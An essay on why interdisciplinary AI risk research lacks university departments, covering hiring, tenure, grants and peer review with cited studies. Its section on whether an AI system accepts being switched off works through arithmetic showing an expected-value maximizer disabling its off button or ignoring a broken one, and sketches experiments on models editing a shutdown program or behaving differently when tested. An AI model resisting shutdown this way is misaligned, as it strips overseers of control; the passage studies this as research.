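# Why interdisciplinary AI risk research has no university department

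## Departments, disciplines and the kinds of AI risk research

Research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence covers how AI systems could do serious harm and how people could prevent it. Some of this work concerns systems already in use, such as software that scores loan applicants. Other work, called catastrophic-risk research, concerns harm on a very large scale, including a loss of human control over AI. Much of the technical work is on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Researchers come from computer science, philosophy, economics, law, mathematics and political science, and a single project often needs methods from several of these fields. Most large universities have a department for each field but no standard department that combines them.

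### What a department provides

A department is the unit of a university that hires and promotes professors, awards degrees and controls a teaching budget. In *The Paradox Of Multidisciplinary Programs*, the chemist Richard Zare likens it to a family because it gives a home to scholars with similar interests and backgrounds. He also considers it the natural unit for teaching, especially for undergraduates. Departments also train doctoral students, some of whom become the field's next professors.

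Tenure is the most valuable thing a department can offer. The American Association of University Professors, on its *Tenure* page, defines a tenured post as an indefinite appointment that a university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closing of a program. A department that tenures someone at forty may be committing to pay them for decades, so its members have good reason to ask whether the candidate's subject will last and attract students.

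Tenured salaries normally come from a university's permanent budget, or "hard money", while "soft money" from grants and gifts pays salaries for a limited time. Under the University of Louisville's *Soft Money* policy, revised in 2025, all tenured and tenure-track posts must be funded by hard money, apart from some old exceptions. A post that began on soft money can become eligible for tenure only if its duties change to become an integral part of the regular academic program and permanent funds can cover the full salary. This is one university's rule, but the pressure behind it is general. According to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB), soft-money jobs involve more research and less teaching, and they give a department no assurance that it can pay a new colleague over the long run. A subject that depends on grants therefore tends to employ people who teach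 little, while much of a permanent budget pays for teaching.

### How departments and disciplines hold each other up

A department belongs to one university, while a discipline is the wider field, with its own training, journals, standards of proof and job market. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs (2014), in *In Defense of Disciplines*, describes disciplines as connecting undergraduate majors, graduate degrees, departments and academic labor markets. He defines a discipline as a broadly accepted field with degree-granting departments at many colleges and universities, a definition that can be applied partly by counting departments.

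Academic departments and the job market for their graduates sustain each other. An economics department trains doctoral students, and other universities hire them to teach the economics major in their own departments. The new professors sit on hiring committees, look for good economists, and train more. A student can write a dissertation on a subject that has no departments, but no employer advertises a job in it. Sensible advisers therefore steer students towards subjects that do have jobs, so few people qualify in the subject and nobody is in a position to argue for a department.

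The best-known account of this loop is by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *Chaos of Disciplines*. *Antecedents and near-term consequences for interdisciplinary dissertators* (Kniffin and Hanks, 2017) quotes Abbott's conclusion that without a radical change in academic hiring "the current social structure of disciplines will endlessly recreate itself". Abbott's explanation, according to seminar notes on the chapter "The Context of Disciplines" (2014), is that disciplines organize both the national market for professors and the inside of each university, including its majors. A reformer who abolished disciplines on one campus would leave its graduates and staff stranded in a national market still organized by discipline.

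Abbott also traces the arrangement to particular American conditions, including many decentralized universities, a period in which faculty jobs grew faster than they ever have since, and aspiring professions that began to require degrees for entry. If that history is right, a new subject today would have more difficulty becoming a department than sociology or psychology did. Abbott's account also suggests that interdisciplinary work will persist without replacing the disciplines. It forms around particular problems, which emerge and fade, while a discipline covers more than any one problem.

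Stephen Turner, whose theory Jacobs builds on, calls disciplines cartels that shut out job-seekers they did not train. Turner thinks interdisciplinary programs so often fail because they lack such a protected market. Jacobs accepts most of this but adds that, because universities copy one another, a field can start such a market only if it is broad enough for nearly every campus to want it. In 2009, more than 850 American colleges and universities offered degrees in physics, while 87 offered them in astronomy, one of the oldest sciences, and another 32 in astrophysics. Intellectual standing does not get a field its departments, and a college can do without astronomists more easily than it can do without physicists.

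Departments hire from other fields more than Abbott's phrase suggests, though. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore traced the doctoral and hiring departments of 107,039 tenure-track professors at American universities between 2011 and 2023, and sorted the departments into 116 fields. Of these professors, 37% worked in a field other than that of their PhD. Even philosophy, mathematics and economics, which have a reputation for being closed, hired 22% to 24% of their professors from other fields. International affairs hired 96% from other fields, so a subject can have its own departments without staffing them mainly with its own PhDs.

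Most of this movement is between similar fields, however. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore measured the distance between fields by comparing the text of their publications. A one-standard-deviation increase in distance was associated with a 64% drop in hiring between two fields. Of the people who did change fields, 77.5% kept publishing on the same topics, either because their work already fit the new department or because they continued their old work there. An economist can move to a finance department this way. AI risk research that resembles a neighboring field's work therefore has a decent chance of being accepted there, but research that joins two distant fields, such as mathematical logic and international law, has no obvious field to join.

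### The kinds of AI risk research

Five strands of research come up again and again, and they differ a good deal in how close they lie to an existing department.

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what goal-directed agents are and how they should reason and decide. A typical question is how an agent should choose when someone else can predict its choice. Researchers use decision theory (the formal study of rational choice), logic and probability.

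AI governance is the study of the laws, institutions, company rules and international agreements that steer AI. Its researchers ask, for instance, whether states could verify that a rival was complying with a treaty on large AI systems. Answering that question takes some knowledge of both diplomacy and computer chips.

Philosophers who work on alignment start from the word "intend" in its definition. They ask whose intentions should count when people disagree, and whether a system should follow what its user asks for or what would be good for the user. They also ask what it would take for a machine to have a goal or to deceive someone.

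Technical machine-learning safety is experimental. Researchers test trained models for dangerous behavior, change the training to reduce it, and study internal calculations to try to explain why a model behaves as it does. They use the same software, hardware and statistics as other machine-learning researchers.

Fairness researchers, whose work is often grouped with AI ethics, study whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly, usually in systems already in use. They might check whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and then ask which kinds of unequal error matter morally or break the law.

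### Will an AI system accept being switched off?

The question of whether an AI system would let its operators stop it partway through a task shows why AI risk research mixes fields.

A decision theorist would begin with a system that picks whatever action has the highest expected value by its own measure. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, being switched off is worth 0, and disabling the off button subtracts 0.1. If there is a 20% chance that the operators press the button, the expected value of leaving it alone is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the expected value of disabling it is 9.9. The system therefore disables the button, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

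The designers could respond by giving shutdown its own value, *s*. Leaving the button alone is then worth 8 + 0.2*s*, which is at least 9.9 once *s* reaches 9.5. But if *s* goes above 10, the system does better by getting itself switched off than by doing its job, so the designers have to keep *s* between 9.5 and 10. Even then, the system has no reason to repair a button that has broken by itself, since a broken button guarantees it the full 10. Researchers call the property the designers want corrigibility, and decision theorists ask whether any consistent set of preferences produces it.

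An economist would look at who knows what. Suppose a system's only aim is to benefit its operator, and it is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the operator and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the operator knows which case holds and will stop the bad one, leaving the decision to the operator is worth 6 on average. The system should therefore let the operator switch it off, for the same reason that a good employee checks with a client. Computer scientists know a version of this model as the off-switch game. If the operator makes the wrong call with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is no better than acting without asking once *e* reaches 0.4. If the system is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by asking, and any chance of operator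 error is a reason not to ask.

Both calculations assume an idealized maximizer, and a machine-learning researcher would want to know whether trained models behave like one. An experiment might give a model a long job on a simulated computer, let it come across a notice that the operators will soon shut it down, and leave the shutdown program where the model can edit it. The researcher would run this hundreds of times, count how often the model edits the program, and then vary the wording of the instructions to see how the count changes. Harder questions would follow, such as whether the model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested, and whether training that removes the behavior in this setting also removes it in others.

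A lawyer would ask who has the authority to order the shutdown, and who pays if a hospital was relying on the system at the time. They would also ask whether a regulator can require developers to keep a working off switch, how an inspector would check, and what happens if copies are running on servers in another country.

These questions depend on one another. The economist's result holds only for a system that is uncertain about what its operator wants, and experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model has anything like that uncertainty. The decision theorist's narrow band gives the experimenter a reason to look for models that leave the button alone but do nothing when it fails. A lawyer drafting a duty to provide an off switch has to decide whether the duty covers upkeep, and the arithmetic above suggests that it should.

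People disagree about how closely the four have to work together. In multidisciplinary work, fields sit side by side, while in interdisciplinary work they merge their concepts, methods and training. Jacobs takes the AIDS epidemic as a comparison. Drug researchers and epidemiologists both mattered, but it isn't clear that either needed extensive training in the other's field. Conferences, review articles and research centers could keep them aware of each other, and Jacobs doubts that a department of AIDS studies would have been the best answer. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, a long forum post, lists dozens of relevant disciplines, from control theory to the philosophy of language, and estimates that between zero and nine active safety researchers have a deep grasp of most of them. It recommends teams of specialists who know a few of the fields deeply and talk constantly,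 on the model of the Santa Fe Institute, which is known for bringing together scientists from different fields. Neither argument requires a new department. On the switch-off question, both seem about half right to me, because the lawyer can take the experimenter's results on trust, but whoever designs the experiment needs to understand the decision theory fairly well.

### Two explanations for a missing home

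The claim to test is that AI risk research has no home department, and that this is because it falls between fields. A home department would hire, promote, teach and grant degrees in the research as part of its own field.

One explanation is that good work exists but the structure of universities leaves no place for it. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the general form of this argument in 1969. He thought that ambitious scholars crowd towards the topics at the center of their discipline, which leaves gaps between disciplines. In a better system, specialties would overlap like the scales of a fish. Anders Sandberg similarly writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a memoir of the Oxford group that studied threats to humanity's future, that academic funders prefer work with "a clear disciplinary home", which the institute did not have when it began. Sandberg worked there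 and is describing obstacles to his own field.

Jacobs thinks Campbell was wrong, because disciplines compete with one another and take up important topics that offer money or prestige. Education has attracted psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, political scientists and economists, and also has its own schools. If AI risk is like education, it should gradually find a place in universities as it gains funding and attention, without any change to their structure.

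The other explanation is that the work had not met any field's standards. Turner describes disciplines as cartels but also sees a benefit in them, because people who share a training can judge the quality of one another's work. A mathematics department that rejects a candidate with few proofs, or a philosophy department that rejects one whose arguments have never been peer reviewed, may be making an ordinary judgment of merit.

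The two explanations predict different things about which work gets accepted. If the problem is a missing slot for interdisciplinary work, then recasting a piece to suit a single field should get it accepted even when it is no better than before. If the problem is quality, then acceptance should follow better proofs and experiments, however many fields the work covers. In practice, both problems can affect the same paper. According to earlier research cited by Kniffin and Hanks, interdisciplinary papers are harder to review because referees come from different disciplines and often have conflicting measures of quality. A paper can then fail a referee's standard because it is broad. The field's youth and small size may also explain much of why it has no department, since on Jacobs's theory most small specialties never get one, whatever their merits.

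Universities support subjects to varying degrees. Physics has a department at nearly every university, while astronomy has its own at some and often shares one with physics. Demography is an established specialty that falls short of being a discipline by Jacobs's count, but demographers still find jobs, many of them in sociology departments. Less established subjects may have a research center but no degree, or only a few courses that depend on one enthusiastic professor. A strand of AI risk research can also be well supported in one way and poorly in another. It may have journals that publish its papers but no department that advertises for its specialists, or its leading professors may have earned tenure for other work before taking up AI risk.

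## Hiring, tenure and grants for work between fields

Departments choose new members by voting on individual candidates. A hypothetical candidate has just finished a PhD on the switch-off question. Half of her dissertation proves theorems about which preferences would lead a system to accept shutdown, and the other half reports experiments on whether trained models tamper with a shutdown program. She applies to philosophy and computer science departments.

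### The search

A department and its dean agree on what position to advertise before anyone applies. Departments tend to ask for what they lack, such as someone to teach a course whose professor has retired. A philosophy department might want an ethicist, and a computer science department an expert in computer vision. The people deciding don't oppose research on AI shutdown, but they don't propose it because none of them work on it. A candidate who studies AI shutdown using both fields therefore finds advertisements that describe at most half of their work.

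A committee of four or five professors then cuts the applications, often hundreds, to a shortlist. On a first reading they rely on things they can judge quickly, such as the candidate's advisers and where she has published. A philosophy committee sees one paper in a journal it respects and three at machine-learning conferences its members have never attended. A computer science committee sees three good conference papers where other applicants have six. Each committee may like the work it understands and still prefer a candidate whose whole record it can judge.

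A useful letter of recommendation compares the candidate with others at the same stage. A decision theorist can rank the candidate's theorems against other recent theorems but has little to say about her experiments. The finalists visit and give a talk, and then the whole department votes. Members often favor people who would strengthen their own group, so a candidate who works between groups can be the second choice of several without being anyone's first. The dean, who has to approve the offer, wants to know what she can teach. Bodies above the committee can also stop hiring, as Oxford's philosophy faculty did to the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020.

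*Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) covers 32,977 people who earned PhDs between 2005 and 2018 and took tenure-track jobs at American universities. It scores the papers from their PhD years by how many fields the references came from and how far apart those fields were. People with higher scores were less likely to start at a top university, even after adjustment for their PhD university, publications, citations and adviser. The overall pattern was absent only in mathematics and computing, which is encouraging for technical AI safety. Even there, it appeared among graduates of top universities who stayed in the subfield of their PhD.

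People who took jobs in a different field from their PhD did not face the same penalty. If that holds for AI risk, the invented candidate might do better as a computer scientist joining a philosophy department than as an unusual philosopher. But the sample includes only people who found tenure-track jobs, so it cannot show how many candidates between fields found none.

### The tenure case

If a department hires her, she will usually come up for tenure after about six years. According to ITHS (2022), a health-research institute at the University of Washington, a candidate for promotion usually submits a packet of work, then the department chair asks outside experts for letters, a committee makes a recommendation, the faculty vote, and the chair sends the case to the dean. At many universities, a provost or president makes the final decision.

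A small field probably hurts a candidate most in the outside letters. The chair needs letters from senior professors who know the work and are not the candidate's friends or co-authors. A young specialty may have only a handful of such people, and in AI safety many of the most knowledgeable researchers work at companies or nonprofits, so a committee may not know how to weigh their letters. If the chair asks a distinguished logician instead, the logician may praise the theorems and say that the experiments are outside their competence. A committee looking for reasons to hesitate can read that honest remark as a doubt.

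*SoK* (2025), a paper on the scope of the joint field of computer science and law, warns that tenure cases are often harder to make in new and interdisciplinary fields. It advises department chairs to begin by explaining what the field is, and notes that many candidates will have published in at least one leading computer science or law venue as well as the joint field's own symposium. In practice, then, a candidate first meets one discipline's standard and does the joint work in addition. That first standard is especially narrow in economics, where Heckman and Moktan (2018) found in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* that papers in five journals strongly influence tenure at the top 35 American departments.

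Colleagues may therefore advise her to put the joint work off. For *Interdisciplinary Research, Tenure Review, and Guardians of the Disciplinary Order* (2025), Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland interviewed 59 people at one prestigious private university, including department chairs, directors of interdisciplinary centers and untenured professors. They describe how departments justify the "expulsion of interdisciplinarity" before tenure. We cannot tell from these interviews how common this is elsewhere. *Tenure and research trajectories* (2025), an analysis of 12,000 American professors in 15 disciplines, found that publication peaks just before tenure and that professors produce more novel work afterwards, though fewer highly cited papers. We would expect this pattern if professors saved their riskier ideas until after tenure. AI systems change every few months, so an idea about them that is saved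 for six years may no longer be worth pursuing.

University rules can soften this a little. Under the University of Arizona's *Guidelines for Acknowledgment and Evaluation of Faculty Participation in Graduate Interdisciplinary Programs* (2026), reviewers should recognize interdisciplinary work in promotion cases, a policy that dates from 1992. But the policy does not provide referees who can judge the work. Cases can also fail above the department level. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Discuss Tenure Denials* reports that the dean Hopi Hoekstra told colleagues that each stage brings a different set of people and different information. A case that depends on a department's understanding of an unusual field must therefore also convince people who do not share that understanding.

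Economics provides a partial counterexample. *How Interdisciplinary Research Affects Tenure Decision at Elite Economics Departments* uses the CVs of 553 tenure-track professors at top-50 universities from 2000 to 2024, matching people who did interdisciplinary research with similar people who did not. Interdisciplinary research had no significant effect on tenure, while papers in the top five journals significantly raised the odds. However, a moderate penalty could go undetected in a sample of this size, and economics departments had already chosen to hire these people. The most likely explanation is that interdisciplinary research does little harm to someone who has also met the discipline's own standard.

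### One post, two departments

A joint appointment, with half her salary from philosophy and half from computer science, could make the invented candidate less likely to be hired, because both departments would have to approve her. If, for illustration, each department would approve her with probability 0.3 and the two judge independently, she gets the joint post with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9% of the time. If either department may hire her alone, she fails only when both refuse, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so she succeeds 51% of the time.

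The two decisions are unlikely to be independent. If their correlation is *r*, the chance of two approvals is 0.09 + 0.21*r*, and the chance of at least one is 0.51 − 0.21*r*.

| Correlation between the two decisions | Both approve | At least one approves |
|---|---|---|
| −0.43 (the lowest possible here) | 0% | 60% |
| 0 | 9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

The two departments' decisions agree more often when both respond to the same thing, such as obvious brilliance or a famous adviser. They can also diverge. Experiments leave the candidate less time for theorems, so a record that persuades the computer scientists may not persuade the philosophers. She then has almost no chance of a joint post, although her chance of finding a single-department job somewhere is at its highest.

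The illustration may be too pessimistic. A department that pays half a salary might be less demanding, and if each approved with probability 0.55, a joint post would succeed about 30% of the time. Deans can also break ties. If each department approves independently with probability 0.3, exactly one approves 42% of the time. A dean who sided with the candidate in half of those cases would raise the success rate from 9% to 30%, the same as for an ordinary post in one department.

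Some universities have written rules for when two departments disagree about a joint appointment. Louisiana State University's *Joint Appointment Procedures* makes one department the "tenure home", but the joint appointment continues if that department strongly opposes a candidate whom the other department and the dean support. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette tells deans to agree, where possible, on a single process for promotion and tenure, which spares the candidate two separate cases. The American Psychological Association's *Appointment, Tenure, Promotion, and Merit Review Considerations for Psychologists* (2014) includes a sample memorandum of understanding for joint posts. A memorandum is most useful before the candidate accepts, when she can still ask which department will choose the referees.

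### Grants, output and survival

Tenure committees also look at grants and publications, and the evidence on these covers many more people. None of the studies samples AI risk researchers, so their results apply only by analogy.

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, obtained all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's main scheme for fundamental research between 2010 and 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 field codes and give each chosen code a percentage. The researchers used these to calculate a score between 0, for a proposal in a single field, and 1, for one divided evenly between very distant fields. On their fitted line, the success rate falls from about 20.5% at a score of 0 to 14.7% at a score of 1. The decline persisted after they accounted for the number of investigators, the main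 field and the type of institution, and it appeared in nearly every field.

A drop of almost six percentage points from a base of 20 is large for someone whose tenure may depend on one grant. Panels may lack the expertise to judge broad proposals, but Bromham and colleagues also allow that interdisciplinary proposals may be weaker on average. The data include no independent measure of proposal quality, so they are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

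Interdisciplinary work can reduce how much a scientist publishes. *Perks and perils of interdisciplinary research* (Leahey, 2018) summarizes a study by Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko of 854 scientists at American research centers and about 32,000 of their articles. A scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity published 24 articles and received 297 citations, while one at the 20th percentile published 26 and received 253. The same scientists also published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the difference in output isn't just due to who chooses such work.

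Combining distant fields slowed publication. Scientists who drew on many similar fields published no less, and those who wrote separate papers for separate disciplines published more. The penalty shrank when people worked with the same collaborators again. In *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, Leahey (2017) attributes most of it to planning and doing the research, before journals see the work. This suggests that the difficulty of the work matters more than prejudice against it. Two fewer articles in a career is a modest loss, but a tenure candidate with six years to make a case has less time to make up for it in citations.

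In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) tracked 154,021 people who earned biomedical PhDs between 1970 and 2013, and measured interdisciplinarity by the share of references outside a paper's main field. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing by year 8, close to when someone who had held a postdoctoral post would face a tenure review. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop publishing. People who began with interdisciplinary work and stayed in research became more disciplinary, especially in the first few years after the PhD.

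Those figures are the strongest evidence that universities lose people who work between fields, but they do not show a simple penalty for breadth. The least interdisciplinary quarter of scientists also left earlier than those in the middle. Scientists who move to a company and stop publishing count as having left, even if no department turned them down.

### Are departments more open than this?

Jacobs objects that disciplines are less closed than their critics suppose, and the 37% of American professors who work outside the field of their PhD are considerable evidence for this. Fields that might take in AI risk research also differ in how open they are. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore report that computer science departments hired 28% of their professors from other fields, while the much smaller field of information science hired 70%, so a candidate may find a job in a neighboring field.

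People who changed fields, though, spent an average of 1.8 more years between the PhD and a first tenure-track job. Once hired, they published 6.3% more papers over five years than colleagues of the same gender and similar career age in similarly prestigious departments. One explanation is that departments hold outsiders to a higher standard, so only the stronger ones are hired. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* gives some support for this. In biology and health, it reports that a 0.1-point rise in a professor's interdisciplinarity score went with 0.65 more papers five years after the PhD among professors at top universities, against 0.33 elsewhere.

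If departments hold outsiders to a higher standard, they are turning away some people who are as good as those they accept, which supports the missing-slot explanation. But the test is weak because it counts papers, and in the placement data those papers had about the same citation impact whatever the professor's score. Also, among people who changed fields, the gain in papers came from those who kept their old topics. Those who changed topics published slightly less than their colleagues, although the difference was not significant.

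Candidates also turn down departments. According to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), the top 1% of publishing AI scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. A computer science department without an AI safety specialist may have tried to hire one and lost to a company. Industry pay matters less for philosophers of alignment and treaty lawyers, because companies pay a smaller premium for their skills, so their absence from a department is better evidence of what the department wants.

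### Cluster hires and cross-school professors

Some universities have tried to bypass departments when choosing which posts to advertise. In cluster hiring, a university picks a theme such as climate change and recruits several specialists at once into different departments. This can create posts that no single department would have asked for. UC Riverside (2020) credits the University of Wisconsin–Madison with pioneering the practice in the late 1990s. Wisconsin hired nearly 150 professors in 48 clusters from 1998 onwards, according to *Faculty Cluster Hiring for Diversity and Institutional Climate*, a report from Urban Universities for HEALTH that The Chronicle of Higher Education summarized.

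People hired in clusters do not necessarily work together. For *Interdisciplinary Cluster Hiring Initiatives in U.S. Research Universities*, Bloom, Curran and Brint surveyed 199 cluster hires at 20 universities and interviewed administrators and cluster leaders. Most respondents belonged to groups that functioned more like small departments, whose members rarely collaborated and pursued their own careers. The survey had no comparison group of ordinary hires, so it cannot show that clusters did no good. But the result is unsurprising if a cluster professor's tenure still depends on a department. North Carolina State University tried to change tenure as well as hiring, and its student newspaper, Technician, reported that cluster professors could have an interdisciplinary tenure committee.

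Johns Hopkins University spent more on individual researchers. In 2013 Michael Bloomberg gave it $350 million, most of it for fifty Bloomberg Distinguished Professorships, and in 2021 the university announced fifty more. Each professor works across at least two fields, usually in different schools. The gift covers much of the cost, so a department gives up little by agreeing to an appointment, which may raise both probabilities in the joint-appointment calculation. The effect of the professorships is hard to measure because Hopkins often chose people who had already succeeded. The astrophysicist Adam Riess, for example, had won a Nobel Prize before he took up his. The posts give established researchers more freedom but do little for the hypothetical candidate, who needs a job at thirty.

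### Would a chair in AI safety drift?

A donor could instead endow a chair, a professorship funded indefinitely by income from an invested gift. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* predicted that this would fail because universities would accept the gift and continue the research their professors had already planned, adding "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broadly human-level abilities.) The commenter thought funding a particular professor's project was safer because a donor can judge the project on its merits.

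The nearest evidence supports only part of this prediction. If departments pulled newcomers towards their own interests, people who change fields should change topics after arriving. Among the field-changers Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore studied, only 13.1% moved from their old field's topics to the new department's, while 34.5% stayed with their old field's topics and 42.9% had been publishing on the new department's topics before it hired them. Most of the field-changers were in their first tenure-track jobs, so they had more reason than a tenured chairholder to please their colleagues. A chairholder who arrives with a serious research program on AI safety will therefore probably keep it.

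Judging by the 42.9%, the pull seems to affect who is chosen. "AI safety" can describe work on the loss of human control or work on making image classifiers more reliable. A computer science department could, in good faith, fill the chair with an excellent researcher whose interests match its own, and the donor might feel cheated. The department chooses again when the first holder retires, by which time the donor may be dead. Few chairs in AI safety, if any, are old enough to have had a second holder, so nobody can yet check how these later choices turn out.

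Universities have good reasons to refuse a donor who asks for a seat on the selection committee. In 2018 George Mason University faced a scandal over old agreements that had given donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a say in choosing professors. A precise description of the field in the deed of gift is easier to defend. The deed could require, for example, that the holder's main research concern human control of advanced AI and that outside specialists in that subject advise on each appointment.

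## Journals, conferences and preprint servers

Hiring committees, tenure referees and grant panels look at where a candidate has published, so journal editors influence every stage of a university career. Suppose the hypothetical candidate turns her dissertation on AI shutdown into a single manuscript that begins with the theorems, and sends it to a journal.

### From submission to decision

When a researcher submits a paper that combines economic theorems with machine-learning experiments, the editor reads the title, abstract and introduction and decides whether the journal's readers would want it. If not, the editor rejects it without consulting referees, which is called desk rejection. An editor at an economic theory journal can reasonably think the experiments belong elsewhere, and an editor at a machine-learning journal can reasonably think the same of the theorems. The rejection letter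 is usually a few sentences long, so the researcher learns little from it about the quality of her work.

An editor who likes the paper then has to find referees. Vesma (2026), in *Possibilities for the peer review of interdisciplinary research*, surveyed 164 researchers at a British university who considered their work interdisciplinary, and interviewed 12 of them. One social science editor said it typically takes fifteen or twenty invitations to get a couple of referees, and sometimes close to a hundred, which leaves no room for choosing a careful mix of expertise. Few independent experts know both halves of the shutdown paper, the same shortage the candidate would face with her tenure letters, so her editor will most likely settle for one referee for each half.

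Referees interviewed by Vesma described how they handle papers they only partly understand. Some told the editor which parts they could not judge. Others quietly asked colleagues for help, and one wasn't sure that journals allowed it. A physical scientist put colleagues' comments into a report and urged the editor to consult one of those colleagues properly. The editor forwarded the comments to the authors instead, and the journal published the paper although the referee still had doubts. Review across fields can therefore let weak papers through as well as hold good ones back. None of Vesma's ten interviewees had received formal guidance from an editor on judging interdisciplinary papers.

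The decision theorist refereeing the shutdown paper objects that its theorems assume a system that maximizes expected value, and asks for a proof that covers a wider class of preferences. The machine-learning referee thinks the theorems are unnecessary and wants the experiment repeated on five more models. Both requests are normal in their own fields. The candidate generalizes the theorem as the theorist asked, but the new version no longer predicts how often a model should tamper with its shutdown program, which was the reason for running the experiments. After reading the revision, the machine-learning referee reasonably asks what purpose the first half of the paper now serves.

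An associate editor told Vesma that the journal routinely advises authors on how to reposition a paper for its readers. Here, the editors would probably advise moving the experiments to an appendix. The candidate could also split the manuscript into two papers. Each would be easier to publish, and the scientists in Leahey's study who wrote separately for separate disciplines did publish more. But neither paper would contain the comparison between theory and behavior that made the project worth doing.

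Of the 82 surveyed authors who had taken an interdisciplinary article through review, only two had never had one accepted. Authors rated the experience 1.7 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. But they volunteered for the survey, and people who had given up on such work had less reason to answer. There is even less evidence from AI risk research, because referee reports are normally confidential. One philosopher, however, has published his objections to a rejected paper on functional decision theory, a proposal about how predictable agents should choose.

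### How broad manuscripts fare

Most studies of interdisciplinary publishing cover only published papers, so they cannot show what journals reject. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, avoided much of that problem by using Institute of Physics Publishing records, which include rejections. They analyzed 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals between 2018 and 2022.

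Each manuscript received one score for the breadth of its topic and another for the breadth of its sources. A classifier assigned fields to the title and abstract, and to the works the manuscript cited. Each score is 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, where *p*ᵢ is the share belonging to field *i* and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields *i* and *j*. A paper within one field scores 0. A paper divided equally between two fields with a similarity of 0.4 scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2) = 0.3, close to the average topic score.

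A manuscript's chance of acceptance was 1.2 percentage points lower if its topic was one standard deviation broader than average, and 0.9 points higher if its sources were one standard deviation broader. These effects are small, since a little over half of the manuscripts in the sample were accepted.

The effects are larger in a model that includes both measures and their interaction. This table converts that model's coefficients into approximate percentage points, relative to a manuscript of average breadth on both measures.

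| Breadth of topic | Breadth of sources | Change in chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 SD broader | +2 |
| 1 SD broader | Average | −2 |
| 1 SD broader | 1 SD broader | +1 |
| 1 SD broader | 1 SD narrower | −5 |

The bottom row describes an uncommon sort of manuscript, since papers on broad topics usually cite a broad range of sources. But the penalty is heaviest there, for papers that pose a question covering several fields and draw mostly on one. A fair referee would mark such a paper down. Xiang and colleagues also suggest, as another explanation, that editors send broad papers to referees from several disciplines, each of whom expects to see their own field cited. Teplitskiy told Hindi (2025), in *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?*, that the trouble with broad topics may be "the difficulty of pleasing multiple audiences".

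Two other results fit the missing-slot explanation better. Both kinds of breadth went with better outcomes in the 28 of the 62 journals that the publisher lists as interdisciplinary or under several subjects, but lowered the chance of acceptance in the other 34. Editors also seem to matter more than referees. Broader topics reduced the chance that a referee recommended acceptance by only 0.4 points, a third of the drop in final acceptances, so some of the penalty probably comes from editors rejecting papers without review or weighing mixed reports.

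The penalty could be larger than Xiang and colleagues measured, because they could score only those of their 224,259 manuscripts that they found in a public database of research. Papers that failed everywhere and never appeared online are missing. Physical-science journals also receive few papers that join distant fields such as computer science and law. The nearest evidence for AI governance is a study by Lee Sigelman, a former editor of the *American Political Science Review*, which Vesma summarizes. In that study, papers whose authors came from several disciplines did slightly better than others.

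In the shutdown paper, the candidate should cite both literatures thoroughly and write the title and abstract for the field of the journal she has chosen.

### How rankings count the result

A department may judge an accepted paper by looking up its journal on a list that rates journals by quality. British business schools use one from the Association of Business Schools. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2011) compared three leading business schools with three British centers for innovation studies, a field that draws on several social sciences to explain how new technologies arise. The list's top-rated journals covered a narrower range of disciplines than its lower-rated ones, so a center that published across many fields had fewer top journals open to it.

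The business schools performed better on the journal list, but measures based on citations to the articles themselves did not support that lead. Four of the five authors worked at an innovation-studies unit and so had a stake in the answer, and six units in one country are a small sample. Still, a narrow list necessarily gives low scores to work in journals it leaves out, and this can affect funding. Rafols and colleagues cite research finding that journal ranks were by far the best predictor of departments' scores in Britain's 2008 research assessment, which helped decide their funding, although the assessors did not formally use the ranks.

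In computer science, the website CSRankings ranks departments by their professors' papers at selected leading conferences. It leaves out TARK and AIES, two of the conferences most open to interdisciplinary work, so papers published there don't improve a department's ranking. The five journals that Heckman and Moktan studied play much the same role in economics.

### Where AI risk researchers have published

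Edited books were an early outlet. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, includes a long chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher without a university post. An editor who commissions a chapter has already decided that its subject is in scope, so the author doesn't have to show that it fits. For the same reason, chapters count for little in tenure decisions. Computer scientists and economists give them almost no credit, while philosophers give some, particularly for a volume from a good university press.

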